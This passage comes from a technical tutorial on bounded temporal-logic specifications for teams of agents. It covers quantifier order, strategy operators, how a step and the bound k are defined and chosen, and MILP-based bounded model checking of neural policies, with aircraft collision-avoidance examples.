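With a deadline of 3 steps, only A docks in time, so [F≤3 dock, 2] is false. The rule rewrites its negation as "at least 3+1−2 = 2 robots stay away from the dock throughout steps 0 to 3", and B and C do.

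A count can always be written as a choice between groups. "At least 2 of A, B and C dock" means that A and B dock, or A and C dock, or B and C dock. Sahin and colleagues use this kind of expansion in one of their proofs, but it soon becomes impractical for writing specifications, because there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 robots out of 20.

Planning tools can avoid the list by treating truth values as numbers. Lv and colleagues, for instance, use integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints. Let z_i be 1 if robot i satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, and let y be the corresponding number for the whole team. Their constraints for "some robot" are y ≥ z_i for every i, and y ≤ z_1 + … + z_n. For a count of m, two inequalities are enough:

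m·y ≤ z_1 + … + z_n ≤ (m−1) + (n−m+1)·y.

If at least m of the z_i are 1, the right-hand inequality rules out y = 0, and if fewer are, the left-hand inequality rules out y = 1.

A count does not specify which robots it includes. This matters only when the robots differ, since two robots without cameras cannot do a job that needs two photographs. For such mixed teams, Leahy, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Robust Algorithms for Task-Based Coordination From High-Level Specifications (ScRATCHeS)*, define capability temporal logic, in which a task can require several agents with particular capabilities. The robots that make up the count can also change from step to step unless the formula prevents it. G≤k [guard, 2] requires two robots on guard at every step, possibly a different two each time, whereas [G≤k guard, 2] requires the same two robots to stay on guard throughout.

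### Agents, runs and strategies

"Every robot can dock" is ambiguous in a second way, because "can" may refer to possible runs or to the robots' choices. The path quantifiers A (all runs) and E (at least one run) express the first meaning. They combine with agent quantifiers much as temporal operators do, and the order again matters.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 share a dock with one slot. Whichever goes first occupies the slot from step 1 to step 4, and the other takes it at step 5. The system has two possible runs, and the deadline is 4 steps.

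| | Robot 1 docks by step 4 | Robot 2 docks by step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes first | yes | – |
| Robot 2 goes first | – | yes |

The formula ∀i E F≤4 dock_i is true because each robot docks within 4 steps on some run, but E ∀i F≤4 dock_i is false because no single run has both robots dock in time. A ∃i F≤4 dock_i is true because at least one robot docks in time on every run, but ∃i A F≤4 dock_i is false because no one robot does so on every run. With a deadline of 5 steps, both robots dock in time on both runs, though they still can't be at the dock at the same time.

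The order of the quantifiers affects how we interpret test results. Each robot may have met the deadline in at least one test even if the robots never all met it in the same test. Similarly, every test may have had at least one robot that met the deadline, even if each robot missed it in some tests. Replacing A or E with a probability threshold raises the same question of order, which a later section covers.

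Strategies add another quantifier. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, read as "coalition C can force", where C is a group of agents. Jamroga and colleagues define ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ as true if there is a joint strategy for C such that φ holds on every run that can result when the members follow it. A strategy assigns an action to each history, and agents outside C may act in any way. The operator therefore combines "there is a strategy" with "for all runs", in that order.

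In the Cracow example, neither drone alone can force the team to visit every location, because the other may fly the same route, but the two together can. ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ means that 1 and 2 can force an outcome together, not that "each of 1 and 2 can" or "1 can or 2 can", which are both false in this case. Both drones reach the far corner whatever they do, so in ATL even the empty coalition can force that outcome.

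The order of the quantifiers inside ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ also matters. Whichever route drone 2 takes, drone 1 can complete the coverage by taking the other. This does not give drone 1 a strategy, because the drones choose at the same time and drone 1 can't know drone 2's route when it chooses.

A small survival game combines all three quantifiers. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, describe a colony whose members must take turns guarding it. In their two-agent example, each agent starts with 2 units of health. Guarding lowers an agent's health by 1, resting while the other guards raises it by 1, and if neither guards, both lose 2. An agent with 1 unit can only rest, and an agent with none is dead. The verdicts below are worked out from these rules.

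| Formula | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| E G≤2 ∀i alive_i | On some run, both agents survive through step 2. | true |
| A G≤2 ∃i alive_i | On every run, at each step up to 2, someone is alive. | false |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G≤1 alive_1 | Agent 1 can force its own survival through step 1. | true |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G≤2 alive_1 | Agent 1 can force its own survival through step 2. | false |
| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G≤2 ∀i alive_i | Together they can force the survival of both through step 2. | true |

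If both agents rest at the start, both are dead at step 1, so not every run has a survivor. Agent 1 can prevent its own death at step 1 by guarding, but this leaves it with 1 unit, so it must rest next. Agent 2 can then let Agent 1 die by resting too, and cannot guard if it also guarded in the first step. If the agents cooperate, one guards while the other rests, then they swap, and both are back at 2 units after two steps. They can repeat this forever.

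When training has fixed a deterministic policy for every agent, no strategies are left to choose, and we only need to check whether those policies succeed on all runs the environment allows. Strategy quantifiers still matter if part of the system can choose. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues study two aircraft whose neural networks issue collision-avoidance advice every second, while the pilots choose among accelerations that comply with it. Their bounded version of ATL can express that one pilot has a strategy that makes the aircraft safe at step k, whatever the other pilot does.

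The example formula, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ X^k safe, concerns only step k. It would still be true if the aircraft were dangerously close at step k−1 and had separated one step later. Conjoining the formulas for steps 1 to k does not solve this, because each may rely on a different strategy, and a pilot can follow only one. The formula must require a single strategy that ensures safety at every step from 0 to k.

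Counts can also go inside the strategy operator. De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, allow statements such as "at least n controllable agents can ensure this against at most m uncontrollable ones". Their agents are interchangeable, so only the number performing each action affects what happens next. In one example, a commander redistributes soldiers among the gates of a fortress each noon, enemies attack at night, and the fortress falls if they outpower the defenders at more than two gates at once. A typical question is whether C defenders can hold the fortress for at least d days against at most V invaders. The formula for this question has a bounded "always" under a strategy quantifier and includes the number of agents on each side.

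### Formulas that do not name agents

For three robots, "every robot docks within 5 steps" can be written without any quantifier:

F≤5 dock_A and F≤5 dock_B and F≤5 dock_C.

Each added robot adds one clause to a requirement on individual robots, but requirements on pairs grow faster. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, consider the property that whenever one robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. Writing this out takes one clause for each ordered pair of robots, so a team of n needs n(n−1) clauses, which is 6 for three robots and 9,900 for a hundred.

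Indexed logics replace the names with variables, as this section has done with ∀i and dock_i. *Reasoning about networks with many identical finite state processes* (Browne, Clarke and Grumberg, 1989) introduced them for systems made of many copies of one process. In Kouvaros and colleagues' version, all agents are copies of a template with labels such as "alive". The indexed proposition (alive, i) is true in a joint state if agent i's part of that state carries the label. For a team of known size, an indexed formula is only a shorter way of writing the clauses, but the same formula applies to a team of any size, which a later section uses.

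Formulas with two variables need a convention about whether both may refer to the same agent. Take "for all i and j, at every step up to k, i or j is outside the corridor". If i and j must be different agents, this means at most one robot is in the corridor at a time. If they may be the same agent, the formula also covers the case i = j, so it requires every robot to stay outside the corridor through step k. Kouvaros and Lomuscio require distinct agents, while the 2024 definition by Kouvaros and colleagues allows them to be the same.

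Indexed logics often restrict where the quantifiers may stand. Kouvaros and colleagues treat only formulas with all their agent quantifiers at the front, and all of those are "for all". "Each robot docks within k steps" has this form, and so does "no robot ever collides", because ∀i can move across G≤k. (Their syntax has no negation, so the user needs a separate label for "not colliding", much as their game has one label for "alive" and another for "dead".) A rendezvous does not fit, because F≤k ∀i p_i has its quantifier inside. It is tempting to require instead that every pair of robots meet:

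∀i ∀j F≤k (p_i and p_j).

Requiring every pair of robots to meet within 3 steps is weaker than requiring all three to meet together within 3 steps. If only A and B are at the meeting point at step 1, only B and C at step 2, and only A and C at step 3, every pair has met, but the three robots have never been there together.

Quantifiers inside temporal operators can also be used to count agents. Suppose robots can leave a building but never return. "It is possible that some robot is outside while another is inside, and that this other robot later leaves while some robot is still inside" can be true only if there are at least three robots. *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-token Systems via the Composition Method* (Aminof, 2016) reports that once agent quantifiers may appear anywhere in a formula, no general algorithm can check such formulas for every team size, even if the agents never communicate.

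A formula with a deadline can also distinguish teams of different sizes. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 model, some actions involve a single agent, and the others wait while it acts. If every robot has to perform one such action, they can all finish within k steps only if there are at most k of them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left "next" out of their logic because it can be used to count agents in this way, so their logic has no F≤k. In the 2024 model, all the agents act at every step, so a bound of 5 gives each robot five actions however large the team is.

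## What a step is and how to choose the bound

The bound k has no practical meaning until the modeller says what a step is. For example, the formula F≤30 dock_A requires robot A to reach the dock within thirty steps. That is three seconds if a step is a tenth of a second of motor control, or half an hour if a step is a one-minute planning round.

### What one step can be

In Kouvaros and colleagues' model, all the agents act at every step, so a step is a round. A turn-based model, where only one agent moves at each step, fits board games better. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, checks trained teams in such games by adding a variable to the joint state that records whose turn it is. An agent that is out of the game still gets its turn but can only pass it on. A round of five agents therefore takes five steps even if three are out, and Gross warns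 that this affects any calculation of the expected number of steps.

PettingZoo, a software library for training teams of agents, has a turn-based interface, in which the environment updates after each agent's move, and a separate *Parallel API* for agents that all act at once. The library can convert one form into the other only under restrictions. For example, a turn-based environment must update only at the end of each cycle. Otherwise, a later agent could see what earlier agents had just done, and its policy might choose a different action.

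For agents built on language models, a step may be a message, a tool call or a turn, and "turn" has several meanings. In an example from Anthropic, an agent repairs a failing program in four turns. The third turn contains two tool calls, one to edit a file and one to rerun the tests. The last contains only text, and the turn limit does not count it. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, one turn is a whole run of the agent, which can include many model calls, tool calls and handoffs to other agents. "Reply within 4 turns" could therefore allow four rounds of tool use or four complete runs.

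LangChain's *Graph API*, part of a toolkit for building such agents, divides a run into "super-steps". Components that run in parallel share one super-step, and those that run in sequence take one each. *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post by nirgi on the company's forum, describes a run in which 77 messages fitted under a limit of 50. A reply explained that the limit counts super-steps, each of which can contain many tool calls.

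### Converting three seconds into steps

Suppose a robot must reach the dock within 3 seconds, and its controller runs at 10 Hz, which means ten ticks a second.

| What one step is | Steps in 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| One control tick | 30 |
| One decision, with the action held for 4 ticks | 7.5 |
| One agent's turn, where all 5 agents move within each tick | 150 |
| One agent's turn, where each turn lasts a tick | 30, or 6 for each agent |

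The bound in the second row needs rounding because 3 seconds falls between step 7, at 2.8 seconds, and step 8, at 3.2. For "reach the dock within 3 seconds", k = 7 is the cautious choice, since k = 8 would accept a robot that is 0.2 seconds late. For "avoid collisions for 3 seconds", the cautious choice is k = 8, because k = 7 leaves the last 0.2 seconds unchecked. The designer can also keep the tick as the step and let the policy change its action only at every fourth tick. Then k stays at 30, but a checker has to follow more steps.

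The last two rows show that, in a turn-based system with five agents, the number of turns in 3 seconds depends on when the physical clock advances. If it advances only after all five agents have moved, 3 seconds is 150 turns. If it advances after every move, 3 seconds is 30 turns, and each agent acts only six times.

Messages and tool calls have no fixed duration. One call may return at once and the next may run for ten minutes, so no value of k corresponds to a 3-second deadline. If the deadline is in real time, the joint state should include the elapsed time, so that "docked and no more than 3 seconds have passed" can be an atomic proposition.

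### What can happen between steps

The truth of a formula depends only on the joint states at the steps, so anything that begins and ends between two steps cannot affect it. Suppose robots A and B occupy neighbouring cells of a narrow corridor and each moves into the other's cell. In a model with simultaneous rounds, they have swapped places by the next step and there is no step at which they share a cell, so "no two robots share a cell" is true. In a turn-based model, A moves first, into the cell where B still is, so they share a cell at the next step and the formula is false.

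The turn-based model can also report collisions that would not happen. If B is driving ahead of A and both move forward at once, A enters the cell B is leaving. If A moves first in a turn-based model, both are in the same cell for one step.

The aircraft example of Akintunde and colleagues shows how much the length of a step can matter. A neural network advises a pilot once a second, and a vertical separation of 100 feet or less from another aircraft is unsafe. In one encounter, the pilot starts about 129 feet above the other aircraft, descending at 22.5 feet per second, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g on the network's advice. The verifier found a separation of 97.7 feet at step 3. The paper's equations of motion give the other values if the pilot keeps accelerating at the same rate.

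| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation in feet | 129.0 | 110.5 | 100.1 | 97.7 | 103.4 |

The aircraft is in the unsafe region for about a second and a half, and only one of the one-second steps falls in that period. A model that recorded the state every two seconds would contain the values 129.0, 100.1 and 103.4 feet, so the check would wrongly find the encounter safe.

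Shorter steps reduce this problem but increase k. Adding a safety margin often takes less computation. Suppose the distance between two drones can change by at most v metres per second, and is at least D metres at two consecutive steps Δt seconds apart. To get closer than D in between, the drones must approach and then separate again, so their distance never falls below D − vΔt/2. With v = 10 and steps of 0.1 seconds, requiring 1.5 metres at every step guarantees at least 1 metre at all times. If the model records only one state per decision, and each decision lasts 0.4 seconds, the same guarantee requires 3 metres at every step.

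### Which steps the bound includes

Within one paper, Akintunde and colleagues start their bounded "always" at the next state but include the present state in their bounded "until".

The paper numbers the states of a path from 1 and evaluates "after k steps" at state number k. Taken literally, "after 1 step" would then mean the present state. But the paper's verbal definition counts k steps forward, and so does its algorithm, which creates a new successor state for every "next". In the aircraft encounter with k = 3, the time until the aircraft pass each other falls from 25 seconds to 22, which is three transitions. The numbering therefore looks like a notation error that does not affect the results. Kouvaros and colleagues use the same rule but number states from 0, which gives the intended meaning.

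"Always" and "until" still differ after this correction. An aircraft that starts in the unsafe region and has left it by step 1 can satisfy both "always safe for k steps" and "unsafe within k steps", which is written with until. Both definitions are valid, but negating one doesn't give the other. Adding "and safe now" to the bounded "always" solves this. The choice doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because the aircraft start at least 129 feet apart in every encounter.

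It also matters whether the bound includes its last step. The version of PCTL that Gross uses allows both F<t and F≤t, and F<30 is the same as F≤29. Software limits can be more confusing because "inclusive" can mean something different there. LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit* has an example with four components, two of which run in parallel, so the run takes 3 steps. With the limit set to 3, the run stops with an error because the limit is "inclusive", meaning that reaching step 3 triggers the error. The bound in F≤3 p is inclusive in the sense that p may still come true at step 3.

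According to Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, the toolkit checks its limits on turns and tokens at the start of each loop. Any tools that the agent requests in its final permitted turn still run to completion, so the last step must include their effects when checking the formula.

### How nested bounds add up

Like the earlier formula about requests and replies, G≤10 (p → F≤5 q) can take more steps to check than its largest bound. If p holds at step 10, q can hold as late as step 15 and still satisfy the formula.

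Kouvaros and colleagues call the number of steps that a formula can look ahead its temporal depth, written td, and define it as follows:

- td(p) = 0 for an atomic proposition p.
- td(φ or ψ) = td(φ and ψ) = the larger of td(φ) and td(ψ).
- td(X^k φ) = k + td(φ), whether the path quantifier is A or E.
- td(∀i φ) = td(φ).

To apply the definition, we unfold the bounded operators. F≤5 q is "q or X q or … or X^5 q", so its depth is 5. The implication means "not p, or F≤5 q", so its depth is the larger of 0 and 5. G≤10 is a conjunction whose last term puts X^10 in front of this implication, so the whole formula has depth 10 + 5 = 15. Bounds add only when one operator is inside another. The formula (F≤10 p) and (F≤5 q) has depth 10 because both windows start at step 0.

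By the last rule, "for every agent" adds no depth. A formula about a hundred robots covers no more steps than the same formula about one, although checking it may take much more work.

### Step bound, episode cap and search depth

The step bound k in a formula is part of the requirement. It is easy to confuse with the test's episode cap, which is the step at which a simulation or training episode stops, and with the checking tool's search depth, which is the number of steps its algorithm unrolls.

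If the search depth is smaller than the temporal depth, the check is incomplete. An algorithm that unrolls G≤10 (p → F≤5 q) for only 10 steps can refute it if p holds at step 3 and q does not hold at any step from 3 to 8. But if p holds at step 8 and q has not held by step 10, the algorithm cannot decide whether the formula is satisfied, because q may still hold by step 13. A search depth beyond the temporal depth adds work without changing the result. The next section explains when a finite depth is enough for formulas without a bound.

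A cap below k leaves some runs undecided, and scoring them anyway can put the measured success rate well below or above the true one. Suppose an undocked robot has a 10 percent chance of docking at each step, and the requirement is F≤29 dock. About 95 percent of full-length runs satisfy it. If the simulator stops at step 20 and the test counts every undocked robot as a failure, the measured rate falls to 88 percent. The error goes the other way for a drone that has a 1 percent chance of a collision at each step and must avoid collisions for 50 steps. Its true success rate is about 60 percent, but stopping at step 20 and counting every collision-free run as a success gives 82 percent.

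Agent toolkits often report reaching the cap as an error. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the error means that the program reached its maximum number of steps before meeting a stop condition, often because of an infinite loop. The error alone does not show that the agent missed a deadline, since the agent may have met it long before the cap. nirgi observed that the toolkit does not return the intermediate state after this error, so anyone evaluating formulas on such runs should record the joint states as the run proceeds.

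### How the agent reading changes k

Suppose each agent in a team of 5 has a 0.1 chance of finishing its task at each step from 1 onwards, independently of the others and of its own earlier attempts. An agent that finishes stays finished. How large must k be for the team to meet the requirement with 95 percent probability?

If each of 5 agents independently has a 0.1 chance of finishing at each step, a given agent is still unfinished after k steps with probability 0.9^k. The property "some agent finishes" fails only if all 5 agents fail to finish at all k steps, which has probability 0.9^(5k). The property "every agent finishes" holds only if each of the 5 finishes within k steps, which has probability (1 − 0.9^k)^5.

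| Requirement | Probability of success by step k | Smallest k for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Some agent finishes | 1 − 0.9^(5k) | 6 |
| One named agent finishes | 1 − 0.9^k | 29 |
| Every agent finishes | (1 − 0.9^k)^5 | 44 |

In general, let n be the number of agents, s the chance of success at each step and c the required probability. The smallest k is then the following value, rounded up to a whole number:

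- for some agent, ln(1 − c) / (n ln(1 − s));
- for one named agent, ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s);
- for every agent, ln(1 − c^(1/n)) / ln(1 − s).

A bound chosen for one reading can be badly wrong for another. At k = 6, the "some agent" requirement has a 96 percent chance of success, but the "every agent" requirement has only a 2 percent chance. Adding agents widens the gap between the bounds the two requirements need, though the "every agent" bound grows slowly. With 50 agents instead of 5, one step is enough for some agent to finish, and 66 steps are enough for all of them.

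The counting conventions also change these numbers. If the agents could already succeed at step 0, each would get k + 1 attempts, and the bounds would be 5, 28 and 43. In a turn-based model, 44 rounds are 220 turns.

Getting all agents to the goal at the same step is much harder if they can leave after reaching it. Suppose each of 5 robots is at the dock with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the other robots and of earlier steps. All 5 are there at a given step with probability 0.00001, so k must be almost 300,000 for F≤k ∀i dock_i to hold with probability 0.95.

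Real agents are rarely independent. If all 5 robots are waiting for the same door, which opens with probability 0.1 at each step and lets them all through, the three requirements in the table all need k = 29. If each robot can start trying only after the one before it has finished, the last one takes 50 steps on average. The formulas give a useful first estimate, but measurements on the whole team should replace it when available.

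### Where k should come from

The best way to choose k is to take a physical deadline and divide it by the step length. A robot whose battery lasts 10 more minutes has to dock within 10 minutes, however well its policy performs. Akintunde and colleagues' aircraft example also has a natural deadline. The aircraft lose horizontal separation after 25 seconds, and a near collision requires them to be close both horizontally and vertically, so the critical steps are around step 25. The experiments go only up to k = 6, with a time limit of two hours per check. This suits the paper's aim of finding early faults, but it leaves out the seconds when the aircraft pass each other.

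A resource limit can also set k. The Strands Agents software, for example, accepts separate caps on turns, total tokens and output tokens for each call to an agent. If an operator will pay for only 20 turns, a requirement to finish within 30 is pointless. But k needs to be smaller than the budget allows if the user needs an answer sooner.

The task sets a minimum for k. A robot that is 12 cells from the dock and moves one cell per step cannot satisfy F≤11 dock under any policy, so a failure at k = 11 is no evidence of how well it was trained. It helps to calculate this minimum for the least favourable starting position and to allow for other robots in the way.

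When none of these is available, engineers often set k to a high percentile of earlier run lengths, such as the 95th. This is reasonable for detecting whether a retrained policy has become slower, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the policy is fast enough, because the bound comes from the old policy's behavior rather than the job's requirements. If the earlier runs had an episode cap, the slowest ones may also be missing from the data. A later section examines a drone study with a deadline of 200 steps, which raises the same question of where the number came from.

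The worst method is to adjust k until the system passes. Raising k can never turn a success for F≤k p into a failure, so a system that reaches p on every test run will pass if k is large enough. Lowering k has the same effect for G≤k p. The robot in the example, with a 10 percent chance of reaching p at each step, succeeds in 88 percent of runs at k = 20 and misses a 95 percent target. Changing k to 29 makes the same robot pass. If someone makes that change after seeing the result, the pass shows only that the robot reaches p within 29 steps in 95 percent of runs.

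### Reporting success as a curve over k

A tester can avoid much of this problem by fixing and justifying k before the test, then reporting the success rate at every k up to the episode cap. Reporting every k needs no extra runs for F≤k p, because the first step at which p holds in a run determines that run's result for every k. The table gives success rates at some values of k for the 5 independent agents.

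| k | Some agent | One named agent | Every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 47% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 52% |
| 29 | over 99% | 95% | 79% |
| 44 | over 99% | 99% | 95% |

Reporting results for a range of k lets a reader with a different deadline look up the relevant row, and it prevents a tester from choosing a flattering k and hiding the neighbouring values. A curve of these results also distinguishes a team that just misses its deadline from one that hardly ever finishes, though both fail at the chosen k.

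For a property that must hold on all possible runs, the equivalent of a percentage plot is the smallest k at which F≤k p holds, or the largest k at which G≤k p holds, together with the range of k that the checker covered.

Reporting a whole range is even more important for formulas that concern only step k, because their verdicts can change more than once as k increases. Akintunde and colleagues used such a formula and found that an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second was in the unsafe region for four steps. These are steps 2 to 5 by their equations of motion, with the pilot again accelerating upwards at a quarter of g, so the check passes at k = 1, fails at those four steps and passes again at k = 6.

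## Checking every possible run up to the bound

Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether any possible run up to step k violates the formula, whereas testing covers only the runs that happen to occur. Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced the method in 1999 for systems such as digital circuits, and researchers have since adapted it to neural policies.

### One query for all runs

The checker creates k+1 copies of the variables that describe a joint state, called s_0 to s_k, and looks for values that meet three conditions:

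- s_0 is one of the permitted starting states.
- For every t from 0 to k−1, s_(t+1) is a possible successor of s_t.
- The sequence s_0 to s_k violates the formula.

For G≤k p, the last condition is "p is false at s_0, or at s_1, or … or at s_k". For F≤k p, each "or" becomes "and".

Any solution is a counterexample, a complete run that an engineer can read step by step. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the formula holds on every run from every permitted start. The original method used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Positions and network weights are real numbers, so many verifiers for neural agents instead use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which extends the integer linear programming described earlier to include real-valued variables.

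### A neural unit as four inequalities

The most common unit in these networks is the ReLU, which turns an input z into the output max(0, z). Its graph bends at 0, so no single linear equation describes it. But if z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 are enough. Akintunde and colleagues use these, with y for the output:

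y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. This is called the "big-M" method because l and u are constants large enough to switch an inequality off. With δ = 1, for example, the third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which is true anyway. Tighter values of l and u usually make the program faster to solve.

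Each layer of a network computes weighted sums, which are already linear, and passes them through units of this kind. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's output is the action. The environment's equations then give the next state from the action and the current state. The checker repeats all these constraints with fresh variables for each of the k steps. This works if every part of the system is piecewise linear, or made up of finitely many linear pieces.

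### A two-step check by hand

Suppose a robot is x metres from the dock and counts as docked when x < 1.5. Its policy is a single unit, a = ReLU(x − 1), and at each step it moves a/2 metres closer. It can start anywhere from 0 to 4 metres away, and it must dock within 2 steps.

The unit's input at step 0 is x_0 − 1, which lies between −1 and 3. With l = −1 and u = 3, the constraints for the first step are

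a_0 ≥ 0, a_0 ≥ x_0 − 1, a_0 ≤ 3δ_0, a_0 ≤ x_0 − δ_0, x_1 = x_0 − a_0/2.

The second step has five constraints of the same form for a_1, δ_1 and x_2. To violate F≤2 docked, a run must also satisfy x_0 ≥ 1.5, x_1 ≥ 1.5 and x_2 ≥ 1.5.

The solver must check four combinations of δ_0 and δ_1. If δ_0 = 0, then x_0 is at most 1, which contradicts x_0 ≥ 1.5. Likewise, δ_1 = 0 contradicts x_1 ≥ 1.5. With δ_0 = δ_1 = 1, the equations give x_1 = (x_0 + 1)/2 and x_2 = (x_0 + 3)/4, so the robot is still undocked at step 2 if it starts 3 metres away or more. One counterexample starts at 4 metres and continues to 2.5 and 1.75.

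If the robot always starts within 2.9 metres, the constraints have no solution, so the requirement holds. It also holds from the full range of starts if we allow a third step, because x_3 = (x_0 + 7)/8 is at most 1.375.

MILP solvers accept ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities. The example therefore uses "less than 1.5", because the negation of x < 1.5 is x ≥ 1.5, which the solver can handle. Akintunde and colleagues restrict the atomic propositions of their logic to strict inequalities for the same reason.

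### Adding agents to the query

With several robots, each robot has its own copy of the policy constraints, and the environment's equations link these copies. The checker negates the requirement, which exchanges "every" and "some" as before, and then encodes "every robot" as a conjunction and "some robot" as a disjunction. With robots A, B and C, ∀i F≤k docked_i is violated when A, B or C stays undocked through step k, and ∃i F≤k docked_i is violated when all three do.

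A conjunction only adds inequalities to the program. A disjunction also needs a 0-or-1 variable for each alternative and a constraint that at least one of these variables is 1. Setting a variable to 1 enforces the inequalities of its alternative.

The checker can also avoid disjunctions by solving a separate program for each alternative. For ∀i F≤k docked_i, it solves three programs, one for each robot that might be late. Each program still has to contain all three robots if they can get in one another's way. For F≤k ∀i docked_i, each program would have to specify an undocked robot for each of the k+1 steps. With k = 5 that makes 3^6 = 729 programs, so it is probably better to keep the disjunctions in a single program.

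### A single agent in a branching environment

Akintunde and colleagues applied this encoding in 2020 to one agent without memory, in an environment where each step can have several possible successors. Their proof that no algorithm can check "eventually" in general without a bound uses the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. For any such machine, they construct a system whose state contains the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two real numbers whose digits represent the tape to the left and right of that symbol. Each step of the system carries out one step of the machine. The formula AF accept, "every run eventually reaches the accepting state", is then true exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for checking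 AF would also solve the halting problem. Checking AF≤k accept only requires following the machine for k steps.

Hosseini and colleagues object to a later version of this proof. They argue that reading the first digit of a number requires a function that jumps from one value to the next, and that ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. This is true for arbitrary numbers, but the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. When the decimal point moves one place to the right, the result lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. A continuous function that rises only in the gaps between these ranges can give the right digit for every number that occurs, so the objection doesn't seem to undermine the result. Hosseini and colleagues' own proof avoids the problem by using recurrent networks, which earlier work had shown can simulate any Turing machine.

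With a bound, the problem is decidable, but Akintunde and colleagues show that checking their bounded logic is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their upper bound is coNExpTime, meaning that a violation may need an exponentially long description and exponential time to confirm. The exact complexity lies between these two bounds.

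Checking bounded safety, AG≤k safe, is easier. The problem is coNP-complete, even for k = 1. Every violation therefore has a short description that is quick to confirm, but no known method always finds a violation or rules one out quickly.

The number of state copies the program needs depends on the path quantifiers. One unsafe run refutes "every run is safe", so the program needs only one copy of the state per step. To refute "some run is safe", the solver must show that every run is unsafe. If each state has b successors, the program then needs a copy of every branch, including about b^k copies of the final state.

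### The aircraft experiment

Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of searching for a run that violates the property. One builds a single program in which 0-or-1 variables choose the successor at each step. The other builds a separate, smaller program for each sequence of choices. This second method can solve the programs one at a time or divide them among eight worker processes, and it stops at the first counterexample.

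They tested both on VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system in the earlier aircraft example. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. A pilot who receives an advisory such as "do not descend" may respond with any acceleration from a quarter to a third of g. The model includes only three values in this range, so there are 3^k programs for k steps, or 729 for k = 6. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one, at one of four rates of descent.

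The table gives the times for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, at which the aircraft is safe at every step tested. The formula covers only step k, so checking the whole period requires all six checks.

| k | Separate programs, in parallel | Separate programs, in sequence | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 10.7 s | 26.1 s | 23.3 s |
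| 4 | 39.6 s | 109.9 s | over 2 hours |
| 5 | 145.6 s | 433.5 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 797.4 s | 2,174 s | over 2 hours |

Finding a violation was much faster. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft is in the unsafe region at step 5. The parallel search found this in 3.8 seconds, and the sequential search took 2.2 seconds because the first program it tried had a solution. The single program took 751 seconds.

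Akintunde and colleagues describe the method as complete, meaning it always gives a definite, correct answer. This is true of the model, but the model allows only three acceleration values, and a value between them could lead the network to issue a different advisory. A search for one bad run could cover these intermediate values by making the acceleration a real variable limited to the permitted range.

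### Several agents, and agents with memory

Also in 2020, Akintunde and colleagues extended the approach to several agents in their work on strategic abilities. Each agent perceives its surroundings through a neural network, but hand-written rules determine which actions it may take. At every step, all the agents act, which changes the environment and each agent's private state, and the networks then produce new percepts. Formulas about what a group of agents can force within k steps also translate into MILP, with the same complexity bounds as for a single agent.

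These bounds do not show the large practical effect of adding agents, whose choices multiply. One pilot choosing among three accelerations at each step has 729 possible sequences of choices over six steps. With two such pilots, there are nine combinations at each step and 531,441 sequences.

Agents with memory need a different encoding. They often use a recurrent layer, whose output depends on its present input and on its own previous output:

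y(t) = ReLU(W_x·x(t) + W_h·y(t−1) + b).

Here W_x and W_h are matrices of weights and b is a vector of constants. An earlier method unrolled such a network into a larger, memoryless network that takes the whole history as input. If a checker builds a separate unrolled network for the action at each of 10 steps, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the layer. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoid this repetition in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. Their program already contains variables for y(t−1), so each step adds only one copy of the layer, for a total of 10.

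### Fast ranges and exact constraints

Hosseini and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2025 in a verifier for teams of agents with memory. It first runs a fast method that may not give an answer, and if it doesn't, the verifier uses the exact method.

The fast method, bound propagation through time, keeps only a lower and upper limit for each variable and updates them at each step. The docking robot example shows how the method works and how it loses precision.

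| Step | Distances the robot can actually have | Propagated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.75 | −3 to 4 |

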